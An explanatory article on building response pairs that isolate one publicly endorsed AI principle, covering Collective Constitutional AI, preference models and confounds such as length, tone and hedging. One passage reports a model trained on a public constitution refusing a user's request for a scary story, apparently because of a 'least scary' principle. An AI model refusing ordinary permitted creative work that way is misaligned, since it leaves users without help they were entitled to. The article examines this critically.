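# Designing Pairs of AI Responses That Test a Single Endorsed Principle

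## How a publicly endorsed statement becomes a choice between two responses

Companies that build AI chatbots publish rules for how the chatbots should behave, and some have asked the public to help write these rules. In one kind of consultation, people read short sentences about AI behavior, such as "the AI should be respectful", and vote for or against each one. A sentence that participants vote to support is an endorsed statement. It doesn't mention any particular question or answer, so two people who both vote for respect can have quite different answers in mind.

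One way to find out what people want in practice is to show them two answers to the same question, only one of which shows the behavior the statement calls for, and ask which they prefer. The question is called the prompt, the two answers are the response pair, and the behavior is the target attribute. The hard part is writing the two answers, because they will differ in many other ways unless someone prevents it.

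Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment, covered the whole process from a public vote to paired responses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology. They published their data and most of their judgment calls, so the experiment is a good example to follow step by step.

### Collecting and selecting the statements

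Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 adults as a representative sample of the U.S. population by age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently read and talked about generative AI, because participants in pilot runs without this filter submitted off-topic statements. The participants used a modified version of Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. The organisers supplied 21 example statements, and each participant had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275, mostly by removing duplicates and nonsense, but also by removing some statements they thought unsuitable for training a model.

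To choose among the 275, the team used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis first sorts the participants into opinion groups, which are sets of people who tend to vote alike; in this consultation there were two. For a statement *s*, the measure is the product, over all the groups *g* in the set *G*, of the probability that a random member of the group agrees:

GAC(*s*) = ∏<sub>*g* ∈ *G*</sub> P(agree | *g*, *s*)

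The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, explains how to estimate each probability in *Group Informed Consensus*, its name for the measure. The estimate is the group's "agree" votes plus 1, divided by its total votes plus 2, so a group with no votes counts as one half. If 45 of 50 voters in one group and 30 of 40 in the other agree with a statement, the estimates are 46/52 and 31/42, or about 0.88 and 0.74, and their product is about 0.65. Although 83 percent of these voters agreed overall, the statement would have missed the 2023 experiment's cut-off of 0.723. To pass, a statement needed roughly 85 percent agreement in both groups, or 72 percent in one if the other was unanimous.

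The team based the cut-off on the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, the written list of principles it already trained its models on, rather than on any theory of how much agreement is enough. The team counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution. Two people then independently split the public statements into distinct ideas, and the team went down the ranking until it had 95 of those too, to keep the two lists comparable for training. Fewer than half of the 275 statements passed. The ranking also doesn't show how much people cared, since a lukewarm "agree" counts as much as a passionate one.

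### From a statement to an instruction

The most important step for a test is splitting each statement into clauses, the smallest parts that each prescribe one behavior. Many statements contain several. The team split the statements to count them, but then merged similar ones, partly so that repetition wouldn't give any idea extra weight. For example, three participants' statements about kindness became one principle that favors the response that is "most kind, honest, objective, and helpful". This principle has four clauses, and a response can easily be kinder than the other but less objective. The finished public constitution had 75 principles, many of them compounds like this one.

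Huang and colleagues also had to reword the statements, because the training method needs an instruction for choosing between two responses. They tried to change the words as little as possible, and "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Even this small change altered the meaning. The voters endorsed a standard that any single response can meet or fail, but the reworded principle favors one response over the other even if both are perfectly respectful. It also sets no upper limit on respect, so a grovelling response could win, although the voters never endorsed grovelling.

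Anthropic's own account of the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), mentions the alternative of asking for the response "most consistent with" one of the voters' statements and inserting that statement unchanged. This would still have turned a standard for responses into a comparison between them. The team decided against it because it departed from the style of constitution that they knew to work.

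### Who applied the principles

A developer who trains a chatbot on human feedback has a language model write two responses to a prompt and asks a person which is better. The developer records the choice as a preference label. With many thousands of labels, the developer can train a reward model, also called a preference model, which "assigns a score to any given question and response" (Kundu, Bai et al., 2023, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*). The developer then trains the chatbot further with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. Any pattern the labels share affects the scores, whether or not the raters intended it.

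In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but used a language model, which they call the feedback model, to label harmlessness. The feedback model received a multiple-choice question containing the prompt, the two responses marked A and B, and one principle drawn at random from a list. The researchers rescaled the probabilities it assigned to the two letters so that they added up to one. A label could therefore be 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and these graded labels worked much better in training than all-or-nothing ones. The feedback model produced 182,831 labels, alongside 135,296 from people.

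Huang and colleagues followed this method exactly. They trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping the data and settings otherwise the same. Participants in the consultation voted on sentences and never saw a response pair. A language model determined what each sentence implied for a particular pair. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they could have shown participants examples of model behavior, and that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to implement it.

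Both models also trained on the same set of prompts, which Anthropic calls "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may have had nothing to do with those prompts. For example, the feedback model might have to apply the principle that favors the response most accessible to people with disabilities to two refusals to help with a burglary. Neither refusal bears on disability, but the model would still return two probabilities, and any difference between them would come from something other than the principle.

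Huang and colleagues state several times that they had no direct measure of whether the finished model followed the public's principles. They tested whole models instead. For instance, human raters chatted with two models at once and picked the reply they preferred at each turn, making 500 choices for each pair of models. The raters found the public model and the model trained on Anthropic's constitution about equally helpful, and the latter slightly more harmless. Results like these cannot show whether the public model became more respectful, or whether anyone preferred it for that reason.

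The team also looked at single replies. When asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution declined, while the other model wrote the story. Huang and colleagues connect the refusal with a public principle that favors the "least scary" response. They may be right, but the evidence is one reply from each model to a prompt that two of the researchers wrote to bring out differences. Even if the principle caused the refusal, it is doubtful that the voters wanted it. A person can believe that an AI should not be scary and still expect it to write a ghost story on request. Nobody asked the voters to choose between a refusal and a story, but researchers could do so with a response pair.

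*SpecEval* (2025) audits 16 models from six developers for adherence to the behavioral guidelines that developers publish. The best result was an average of 84 percent, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's constitution. Such a score measures how well a model's behavior matches a text, but not whether the people who endorsed a sentence would prefer the behavior that complies with it.

### Public consultations in 2025 and 2026

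Later consultations worked more directly with AI responses. In August 2025, OpenAI published *Collective alignment*, a study in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four responses to each prompt instead of voting on statements. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model that ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behavior. The rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time, but OpenAI warns that some of this agreement may come from the model's earlier training on human preference data rather than from the rules. The company then used the participants' rankings and explanations to propose changes to the rules, some of which it adopted. It did not take the final proposals back to the participants.

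In January 2026, OpenAI researchers released more of the study's data in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), including criteria that participants had written and rated to explain what they wanted from a response. In March 2026, OpenAI said in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* that it was investing in such public feedback. The 80 percent figure applies to an older version of the rules, which OpenAI reorganized around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). Anthropic took a different approach with its current constitution, published in January 2026, which had more than a dozen outside reviewers, including two who teach at Harvard Law School, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026).

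Starting a consultation from responses brings it closer to what people will encounter in use, but makes a preference harder to trace to one principle. OpenAI had a model write three of the four responses to each prompt to represent different opinions about the best answer, so the responses could differ in content, tone and length at once. A participant who ranks one above another is reacting to each response as a whole.

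### Why an ordinary pair does not reveal the cause of a preference

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Preferences* that "principles are underdetermined by preference annotations", meaning that the same label can rest on several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. Their example comes from HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated response pairs. A user writes, in nonsense words, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response apologizes for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other offers help, names the two words it cannot interpret and asks for context. The rater preferred the second response.

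This pair could count as evidence that people like respectful AI, or that they like detail, since the preferred response has 53 words and the other has 21. The preferred response also describes itself as engaging in "respectful" conversation, which might have swayed the rater by itself. In a written explanation, the rater objected to the short response's tone, which came across as a little snarky and dismissive. Bell and colleagues also reproduce a pair in which a user asks for an in-depth explanation without naming a topic. The rater again preferred the longer response, but this time for its structured and detailed plan. The written reasons help distinguish two labels that look alike, though they are only the raters' own accounts of choices they had already made.

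A little algebra makes the difficulty exact. Suppose a rater's liking for a response *x* is a weighted sum of its features,

*r*(*x*) = *w*₁*f*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ(*x*),

where *f*₁ might be how respectful the response is, *f*₂ how long it is, and so on, and each weight *w* is how much the rater cares about that feature. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, the probability that the rater prefers A to B is

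P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))</sup>).

The preference therefore depends on *r*(A) − *r*(B), which is the sum over all features of the feature's weight times the difference between the two responses in that feature. A label is evidence about this sum rather than about *w*₁ alone. For example, if A is more respectful and longer than B, a rater who cares only about respect and a rater who cares only about length will both tend to choose A.

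If the respectful response is also the longer one in every pair, collecting more labels shrinks the margin of error but does not show whether raters prefer respect or length. If respect and length vary independently from pair to pair, an analyst can estimate their weights separately, but only for features that the analyst has thought to measure. The other remedy is to write the two responses so that they differ only in respectfulness. All the other terms then drop out of the sum, and a consistent preference for A means that *w*₁ is positive.

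Real raters do not add up features this neatly, and two responses cannot always differ in only one feature. For example, a response that presents several sides of a dispute will usually be longer than one that presents a single side. Off-target differences are those that the clause being tested does not call for, and the designer of a pair has to decide which differences these are.

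## What it means for two responses to differ only in what a statement governs

The designer of a pair has to choose the target attribute before judging which differences between the two responses are off-target. The endorsed statement rarely determines which attribute to choose.

### From a clause to a target attribute

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* includes a principle that favors the response "least likely to provide information without high confidence in the validity of that information". People can reasonably read this single clause to mean either that the assistant should say when it is unsure of a claim or that it should withhold the claim.

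Suppose a user asks when the bridge in a small town opened, and the assistant has found only one unconfirmed web page, which gives the year 1931. Whether an answer follows the clause then depends on the reading:

| Answer | If the clause means "say that you are unsure" | If the clause means "withhold the claim" |
|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1931." | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| "It probably opened in 1931." | Follows it | Breaks it |
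| "I don't know when it opened." | Follows it, since it makes no claim | Follows it |

Comparing the bare date with "I don't know" can't show which reading raters have in mind, because on both readings the first breaks the clause and the second follows it. A rater who picks the bare date may also simply want an answer. Each reading needs its own pair. To test whether raters want the assistant to say that it is unsure, a designer can compare the bare date with a hedged one, which adds a word or phrase such as "probably" to weaken the claim. To test whether they want it to withhold doubtful claims, the designer can compare the hedged date with no date.

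Taken literally, the clause favors withholding the date, since even a hedged date is information that the assistant gives without high confidence. Other principles on the list fit better with answering and admitting doubt. One favors the response that most encourages the user "to look to other sources", and another favors the response that presents the assistant as "not having the definite answers to everything". But the voters who supported this principle may not have supported the others, so the others don't settle how to read it.

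The "say that you are unsure" reading is easier to test because both answers can give the same year. The target attribute is then an expression of doubt about that claim. An answer that withholds the year also leaves the question unanswered, and raters may care more about that than about confidence.

The designer then has to choose prompts. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, a study of which attributes reward models favor, point out that whether a response has an attribute can depend on the question. A recipe is helpful if the user asks about cooking but not if they ask about history. Likewise, expressing doubt follows the clause only if the assistant has a reason for doubt, so "two plus two is probably four" is a worse answer than "four". Good prompts for this clause are questions on which the assistant has some evidence but not enough to be sure. Asking a language model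 how confident it is would be a poor way to find such questions. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models reported 94 percent confidence on average, however good their explanations were. It is safer to pick questions with few or conflicting published sources.

Researchers have matched principles to prompts in two ways. Bell and colleagues scored a principle by how well it predicted people's choices. They let the language model applying the principle abstain on pairs where the principle wasn't relevant, and counted only the relevant pairs. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI instead started from the principles, choosing 225 clauses of its Model Spec and writing 596 short conversations to test them. At least one researcher reviewed each conversation for realism and for whether it meaningfully tested its clause.

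Each conversation also has a note on what following the clause means in that case. In one, a developer has told the assistant to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. According to the note, only a single haiku complies. Designers of response pairs could write the same kind of note, because writing it would make them state the one point on which the two responses should differ.

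Finally, the designer has to decide how far apart the two versions should be. "Probably" expresses slight doubt, and "I'm really not sure, and I could easily be wrong" expresses much more. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of how to help people deal with uncertainty in long AI responses, lists other ways such wording varies, including whose uncertainty it describes and how much of the text it covers. If the versions are too similar, raters may not notice the difference, and a lack of preference will mean little. If they are too far apart, raters may reject an exaggerated form of a behavior they would otherwise like.

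The wording "least likely", like "most respectful", sets no limit, so it would reward an answer buried in caveats. The fairest pair has one response that clearly falls short of the voters' standard and another that meets it without going much further. Designers who can collect more ratings might write a bare, a mildly hedged and a strongly hedged version and compare each with the next, since liking can rise with more hedging and then fall. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) make this point about conciseness in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They expect the best length to lie between too short and too long, and to be shorter for a summary than for creative writing.

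### Differences that come with the attribute

Another principle on the public list favors information "that reflects all sides of a situation". If a user asks whether a city should close its center to cars, an answer that gives only the case for closing it might take 80 words. An answer that also gives the case against, in equal depth, will take about 160. The extra length is an entailed difference, because presenting a second side takes words.

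Suppose the designer worries that raters like long answers, and so makes the two equal in length. Cutting the balanced answer to 80 words leaves about 40 for each side, so raters have to choose between a thorough case for one side and a sketch of both. Padding the one-sided answer to 160 words means adding more evidence for that side or adding filler, and either could sway raters. Either change removes part of what the clause requires or adds something it doesn't mention. People who get balanced answers will also get longer ones, so if raters find the length tiresome, their ratings should reflect that drawback.

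In terms of the weighted sum from the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in a rater's liking for two responses A and B has three parts:

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = *w*₁Δ*f*₁ + Σ<sub>entailed</sub> *w*ₖΔ*f*ₖ + Σ<sub>off-target</sub> *w*ₖΔ*f*ₖ

Here Δ*f* is the difference between the responses in one feature, and *f*₁ is the target attribute. In a minimal pair the off-target sum is zero and the entailed sum is unchanged, so raters respond to the attribute and whatever it entails. A designer who also wants to know how much of a preference comes from length can run a separate comparison with the padded one-sided answer. This tests only whether raters would rather spend the same reading time on one side or on several.

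How strictly to define "necessarily" is open to dispute. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer advise researchers who study attacks in political advertisements not to adjust for tone, because a negative tone is a consequence of the attack and therefore part of what the researchers are studying. They would give the same advice even if someone could somehow attack an opponent in a positive tone.

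A stricter rule seems better for testing an endorsed statement. A difference between the responses is off-target if a competent writer could follow the clause being tested on the same prompt without producing that difference, even if it is common in practice. Balanced answers may often include headings and a closing disclaimer, but these are off-target because the voters asked only for all sides.

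For the principle that favors "clear and concise answers," the two responses should have the same content but different lengths, because length is the attribute being tested, or close to it. If the shorter answer leaves out a necessary step, a rater may reject it as incomplete and still like concise answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that complete responses are rarely succinct, so a collection of ordinary responses contains few examples that could separate completeness from concision. The designer therefore has to write a response that keeps all the information and drops the repetition.

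If one response is 80 words longer than the other, the extra length can be the target when the clause is about conciseness and an entailed difference when it is about balance. If the clause is about respect, the extra length is off-target, because a writer can be respectful in few words.

### Three senses of "only"

Even when the target is settled, "the responses differ only in this" can mean that few words changed, that one attribute changed, or that one of the rater's beliefs changed. A pair can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

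Counting words is the most familiar of these, and it follows the practice of linguists. A minimal pair in linguistics is two words that differ in a single sound, such as "pat" and "bat". If speakers hear two different words, the sounds *p* and *b* must be distinct units of their language. Researchers who test language software adapted the idea in contrast sets. They slightly edit a test item, such as a film review that a program has to classify as positive or negative, so that the correct classification changes, and then check whether the program's answer changes too. More recently, *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) used minimal pairs to check estimates of how much each feature of an item contributes to a language model's own choices.

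A linguist can change one sound in a word and leave the rest alone, but the features of a response don't separate as neatly. Reber and colleagues show a film review that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote from negative to positive. The reviewer claims they gave the film a 2 instead of a 1 out of kindness, and calls it without a doubt the worst movie. The model changed only "worst" to "best" and kept the remark about the score, so the new review contradicts itself. Readers might dislike it for that reason, whatever they think of praise. A fair test of presenting all sides, on the other hand, needs many new words. A small edit makes it easier to see what has changed, but it doesn't guarantee that only one attribute did.

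Changing one attribute is the standard that researchers in causal inference use, and they express it with potential outcomes. These are the results that would follow if the same case received one treatment or the other. The average effect of an attribute is

E[*R*(*Y*(1)) − *R*(*Y*(0))]

*Y*(1) is a response to a given prompt with the target attribute, and *Y*(0) is the same response without it. *R* is how much a rater likes a response, and E is the average over the prompts, responses and raters in the study. Reber and colleagues apply this formula to a reward model's scores and give the prompt its own symbol. They require *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) to differ only in the attribute. When the attribute entails other differences, the definition has to allow them, or no such pair could exist.

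An assistant writes only one of the two versions of a response, so somebody has to construct the other. Adding doubt to answers that lacked it may change raters' liking by a different amount than removing doubt from answers that had it, and Reber and colleagues see no reason to expect the two effects to match. The clause about confidence is meant to correct an assistant that states doubtful claims flatly, so it makes sense to start from flat answers and add the doubt.

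The difference in *R* between two responses can be calculated from how often raters choose each one. If 65 percent choose the hedged answer, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the difference at ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, and an even split puts it at zero. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note, the choices don't determine the absolute level of *R*. Adding the same amount to *R* for both responses to a prompt wouldn't change the probability of any choice.

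A designer might instead take existing responses and compare the ratings of those that express doubt with the ratings of those that don't. This comparison combines the effect of expressing doubt with the effect of everything that tends to come with it. Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, separate these two parts of the effect of reading texts with a given feature. A social network deciding which posts to promote can use the combined effect, since it chooses among existing posts. But someone who wants to know whether raters favor one behavior needs the effect of that behavior alone.

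Showing raters the texts at random doesn't remove the effect of other features that vary with the one being tested. In an invented example from Fong and Grimmer, attack advertisements reduce turnout by 8 percentage points and advertisements about policy raise it. Because the attack advertisements are less often about policy, a simple comparison of averages gives a reduction of 10.7 points, even though people were assigned advertisements at random.

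Political scientists used texts as experimental treatments well before anyone tested chatbot responses this way. Fong and Grimmer's *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora* (2016) proposed a method for finding which features of a collection of texts affect readers. Earlier analyses had to name the features in advance. Their later paper uses the term latent treatment for a feature that a researcher can change only by changing the text. It covers 51 articles, from two leading journals, that used texts as treatments. Of the 29 survey experiments among them, 66 percent risked confusing the intended feature with another one, and 97 percent used only one text for each condition. In one study, a message that appealed to readers' ethnic or community identity urged them to vote, while the comparison message urged them to recycle. Only the first mentioned voting and the month of the election, so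 no analysis of the responses could isolate the effect of the appeal to identity.

Tierney and colleagues tried to change one attribute by having people edit one another's writing. They asked participants to write political arguments with or without intellectual humility, which they defined as respecting others' beliefs, considering counterpoints and admitting one's own uncertainty. Other participants rewrote each argument to reverse its humility and keep everything else the same. About 1,400 more participants rated the results on five-point scales. The humble versions scored 0.57 points lower for aggressiveness, but also 0.17 lower for informativeness and 0.16 lower for how much they persuaded the reader.

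These figures are relevant to the bridge example because admitting uncertainty is one part of humility, but the experiment can't show which of the three parts made the arguments less persuasive. One humble edit also softened the argument's demand, not just the author's certainty, when it changed "needs to be passed immediately" to "should be passed soon" in a sentence about gun control.

The drop in informativeness is odd if the editors kept the content the same. One explanation is that the edits changed what readers believed about the author. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied this problem by giving 3,080 American respondents a story about a country developing nuclear weapons. They told some respondents that the country was a democracy and others that it was not, then asked whether they would support attacking it. They also asked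 about ten characteristics of the country as of ten years earlier, including its religion, wealth, trade with the United States and region of the world. In the basic version, the two groups' answers differed on all ten. Respondents who read "a democracy" also pictured a richer country that was more likely to be an American ally. Although only the label had changed, the researchers couldn't attribute the difference in support for an attack to democracy alone.

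The condition that failed is information equivalence. In their notation,

*B*ᵢ(*Z*ᵢ = 1) = *B*ᵢ(*Z*ᵢ = 0) for every respondent *i*

where *Z*ᵢ is the version that person *i* reads and *B*ᵢ is what the person believes about the background of the story. The version should change the belief under study and leave the background beliefs alone. Respondents don't have to be careless to violate this. Many democracies are rich, so anyone who reasons well about an unnamed country will use the label as a clue.

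Raters may infer more from "It probably opened in 1931" than the test intends. The hedge should change only their belief that the year is certain, but they may also conclude that the assistant is ignorant, or that the other answer came from a better system that had checked. Both answers come from the same assistant with the same web page, so that conclusion is false, but it is reasonable because people who hedge often do know less. The pair can therefore fail as a test of whether raters like candor, even though the answers differ by only one word and one attribute.

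Raters won't always think less of an author for hedging. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) summarizes research in which hedges made arguments seem less sound and their authors less credible, but also research in which descriptions of medical studies seemed more trustworthy with hedges. The effect probably depends on how much certainty the reader thinks the subject allows.

Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. Asking respondents to treat the story as abstract and not about any particular country had little effect. Adding details, such as the country's alliances and trade, reduced the differences on those matters and closely related ones but not on others. Building a chance event into the story worked best. An officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president dies and the army takes power, and in the other the president survives and the country stays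 democratic. Because chance decides the outcome, respondents can infer little about the rest of the country from its type of government.

A designer of response pairs could borrow the last two remedies. The instructions could say that both answers come from the same assistant, which had found one unconfirmed page, or that a random setting decides whether the assistant mentions its doubts. Raters also need to know about the web page to recognize that a date stated without a hedge breaks the clause, although this makes them better informed than ordinary users, who see only the answer. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that fixing a detail which the factor itself would influence can introduce new bias. For example, telling raters that the user went on to check the year would fix something that a hedge might have affected.

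Fong and Grimmer are concerned with the text itself, before readers infer anything from it, so their remedy is different. They recommend using many texts for each condition and adjusting for features that vary among them, but this will do little about an inference that every hedge tends to prompt.

### From "raters preferred this version" to "raters favor this behavior"

If most raters choose the hedged answers, the conclusion that they favor an assistant that admits doubt depends on at least seven premises.

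1. The hedged answer does what the voters asked for. Anyone who thinks the assistant should withhold doubtful claims will object that both answers break the clause. The designer can state the chosen reading openly and ask a separate group which responses follow the original statement. OpenAI did something similar when people labeled sample responses as following its rules or not, and reviewers investigated cases where the written note gave a different verdict. If most people say that "probably" isn't enough, the pair tests something the voters didn't endorse.

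2. Nothing else in the text made raters choose it. Nobody can list every feature of a response, so nobody can show that two responses match on all the others. Fong and Grimmer require less than a perfect match. It is enough that raters don't care about the remaining features, or that those features are unrelated to the target attribute across the whole set of texts. If the hedged version reads a little worse in some pairs and a little better in others, the differences cancel out. They don't cancel if it reads worse every time, and that can easily happen when the same language model writes every hedged version.

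3. Raters thought equally well of the assistant in both cases. They may not have, for the reasons above, and background information will reduce the problem without removing it. Dafoe and colleagues advise researchers to work out which way the remaining bias runs. If raters think less of an assistant that hedges and still choose the hedged answer, the bias works against the result and makes it more convincing. If they choose the bare date, the result is ambiguous.

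4. Raters reported their own preference. When two answers differ by one word, a rater can easily guess what the researchers are studying and may try to please them. Mummolo and Peterson, in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this worry by repeating five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and telling a random selection of them what the researchers intended. The results didn't change. This is reassuring, although a rater who sees both versions side by side may feel more pressure to respond to the difference than someone answering a political survey.

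5. The overall result describes the people behind it. Suppose half the raters have a liking difference of +2 in favor of the hedge and the other half have −2. About 88 percent of the first half and 12 percent of the second will choose the hedged answer, so the total comes out at 50 percent, as if nobody cared. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend looking at groups as well as averages. This suits statements from the 2023 consultation, because the measure that ranked them rewarded agreement within both opinion groups. They also warn against letting raters write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, tend to ask specialized questions and to like detailed answers, so their tastes would become mixed up with their topics. Assigning prompts at random avoids this.

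6. Raters would choose the same way on other questions and with other wordings. One pair gives only what Fong and Grimmer call a local effect. A preference for "probably" in an answer about a bridge may not carry over to a question about medicine, or to a longer admission of doubt. More ratings of the same pair won't help. The designer needs many prompts and several ways of expressing doubt, and should limit the conclusion to the range those cover.

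7. Preferring a response in a comparison amounts to favoring the behavior. This premise is the hardest to defend. Raters may dislike both answers and choose the less bad one, and someone who likes a single hedge might hate an assistant that hedges in every reply. The designer can partly meet these objections by letting raters reject both answers and by showing them longer exchanges. A further difficulty is that hedging pays off later. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews research in which confident speakers seemed persuasive at first but lost credibility once they proved wrong, while people who had hedged kept more trust. A rater who compares two answers about a bridge never learns whether it opened in 1931. The rater sees the drawback of the hedge, a less definite answer, but not the occasion on which it would have helped. Researchers could tell raters afterwards which answers were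 wrong and ask them to choose again, but the second choice would be a judgment made with hindsight, which users don't have when they read an answer.

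## How length, tone, helpfulness and quality get into the comparison

The quickest way to make a response pair is to ask a language model for one answer that follows the clause and another that breaks it. For the question about the bridge, the model might admit doubt by writing, "Great question! Records for this bridge are limited, but based on one unconfirmed web page, it may have opened around 1931. I can't verify this, so I'd recommend contacting the local historical society." It might leave the doubt out by writing, "The bridge opened in 1931. This is a well-known fact and there is no doubt about it whatsoever."

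Under the clause, the two answers should differ only in whether they express doubt about the year. But the candid answer is also nearly twice as long, compliments the user and suggests somewhere to ask. The other answer boasts of a certainty that few assistants would claim. A rater who picks the candid answer may value candor, or may just want the advice or dislike the boasting.

Some of the evidence about such differences comes from human raters, and the rest comes from reward models and model judges (language models asked to pick the better response). People and models often disagree about the same pair, so a finding about models is weak evidence of how the public would choose.

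### Length and format

Language models add unnecessary words. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this and lists common forms, including restated questions, generic caveats and stock openings like the compliment above. It also cites research in which models sometimes wrote more when they were uncertain. An instruction to express doubt, cover several sides or be considerate encourages these habits, so the response that follows the clause will tend to be longer.

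Human raters also tend to prefer the longer answer in ordinary response pairs. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human judgments of 2,205 response pairs in seven languages. An annotator chose the better response in each pair, or marked a tie, on overall quality and four narrower criteria. The table shows how often annotators preferred the longer response overall, after an adjustment for ties.

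| Language | Response pairs | Preference for the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 200 | 86.7% |
| French | 103 | 78.0% |
| Urdu | 200 | 68.5% |
| Yoruba | 200 | 63.9% |
| English | 1,242 | 60.9% |
| Spanish | 86 | 58.4% |
| Norwegian | 174 | 58.3% |

The gaps between languages are large, but language may not be the cause. The English set has many more prompts, and older models wrote most of its answers. Only one annotator labeled each pair, and 15 annotators covered all seven languages, so the Hindi figure may reflect the taste of a few people. The figures also don't show that people like length itself, because longer answers often have more content, as Mikhailov and colleagues point out.

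Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate the two with controlled pairs. They studied five features that language models tend to overuse: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrite the exaggerated version to remove it. They paired the two rewrites so that any changes caused by rewriting itself would affect both responses. Three people judged each pair, choosing one response or a tie and giving a short reason, and the majority decided. For four of the features, the judges were paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom who had passed a qualifying test. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were about technical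 research on language software.

In these pairs, people usually preferred the shorter answer. They chose the lengthened one in 30 of the 89 pairs that had a clear majority (33.7 percent). When raters choose the longer of two ordinary answers, they may therefore be choosing it for its extra content rather than its length.

The lengthened answers also differed in content and wording. GPT-4o was told to add length and change nothing else, but in the published example it turned a 10-word sentence about the benefits of exercise into a 41-word sentence that recommends 30 minutes a day and replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification through resistance training". Some raters may have rejected the pompous wording, so the result is good evidence that people dislike padding but weaker evidence about length itself.

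People seem to like structure. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from existing preference data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response was structured, people had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. The structured answers may also have been better in other ways, but the preference was even stronger in the controlled pairs. There, people chose the structured versions about as often as reward models, which chose them 89.5 percent of the time. If a designer lets the language model put headings and bullet points in only the balanced answer, raters who don't care about balance could still prefer that answer by a clear margin.

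Raters also differ in how much they value length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalyzed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had rated in late 2023. Among answers to the same prompt, length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with ratings as text features meant to capture qualities such as factuality and safety. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. If the balanced answer is the longer one, a group of raters who like long answers would make balance look more popular than it is.

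For a clause about presenting all sides, the words needed for the second side are an entailed difference and should stay, even if they make the response harder to understand as well as slower to read. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), each additional 100 words in an AI tutor's reply was associated with about 20 percent lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn. The study did not vary length on purpose, so the association may have arisen because more confused students drew longer replies.

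The greeting, the restated question and the closing summary are off-target. The right length depends on the prompt. The annotation guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) ask people to judge verbosity against what the prompt calls for, so a bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, and a "yes" with a restated question and an explanation is verbose. Two responses of the same length can therefore get different ratings. Checking whether each sentence serves the question or the clause is better than matching word counts.

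### Tone

An instruction about one claim can change the tone of the whole answer. If a designer tells a model to express uncertainty about a date, it may sound unsure about everything else in the answer too.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, ran an early controlled test of how people react to tone. They gave several language models hidden instructions to sound either cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritative and very knowledgeable. Other instructions asked for either simple language suited to a child or complex language with technical terms. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the 1,500 answers from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers sounded.

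The unassertive answers received the lowest quality ratings, and the assertive ones scored slightly above the ordinary ones. Crowdworkers thought the unassertive answers had more factual errors than the ordinary ones, but when Hosking and colleagues checked a sample themselves, they found fewer, apparently because the unassertive answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Crowdworkers were also less likely to spot errors in assertive answers. Across all the answers, perceived assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, although the researchers couldn't tell whether assertive answers seemed better or better answers seemed more assertive.

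Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *compar:IA*, which describes more than 250,000 votes from the French government website of the same name, where the public compares chatbots. They say visitors may favor answers that are longer, more confident or fuller of emojis, even when the information is about as good. They list this as a limitation but haven't measured it, and they consider it difficult to separate from what people genuinely prefer.

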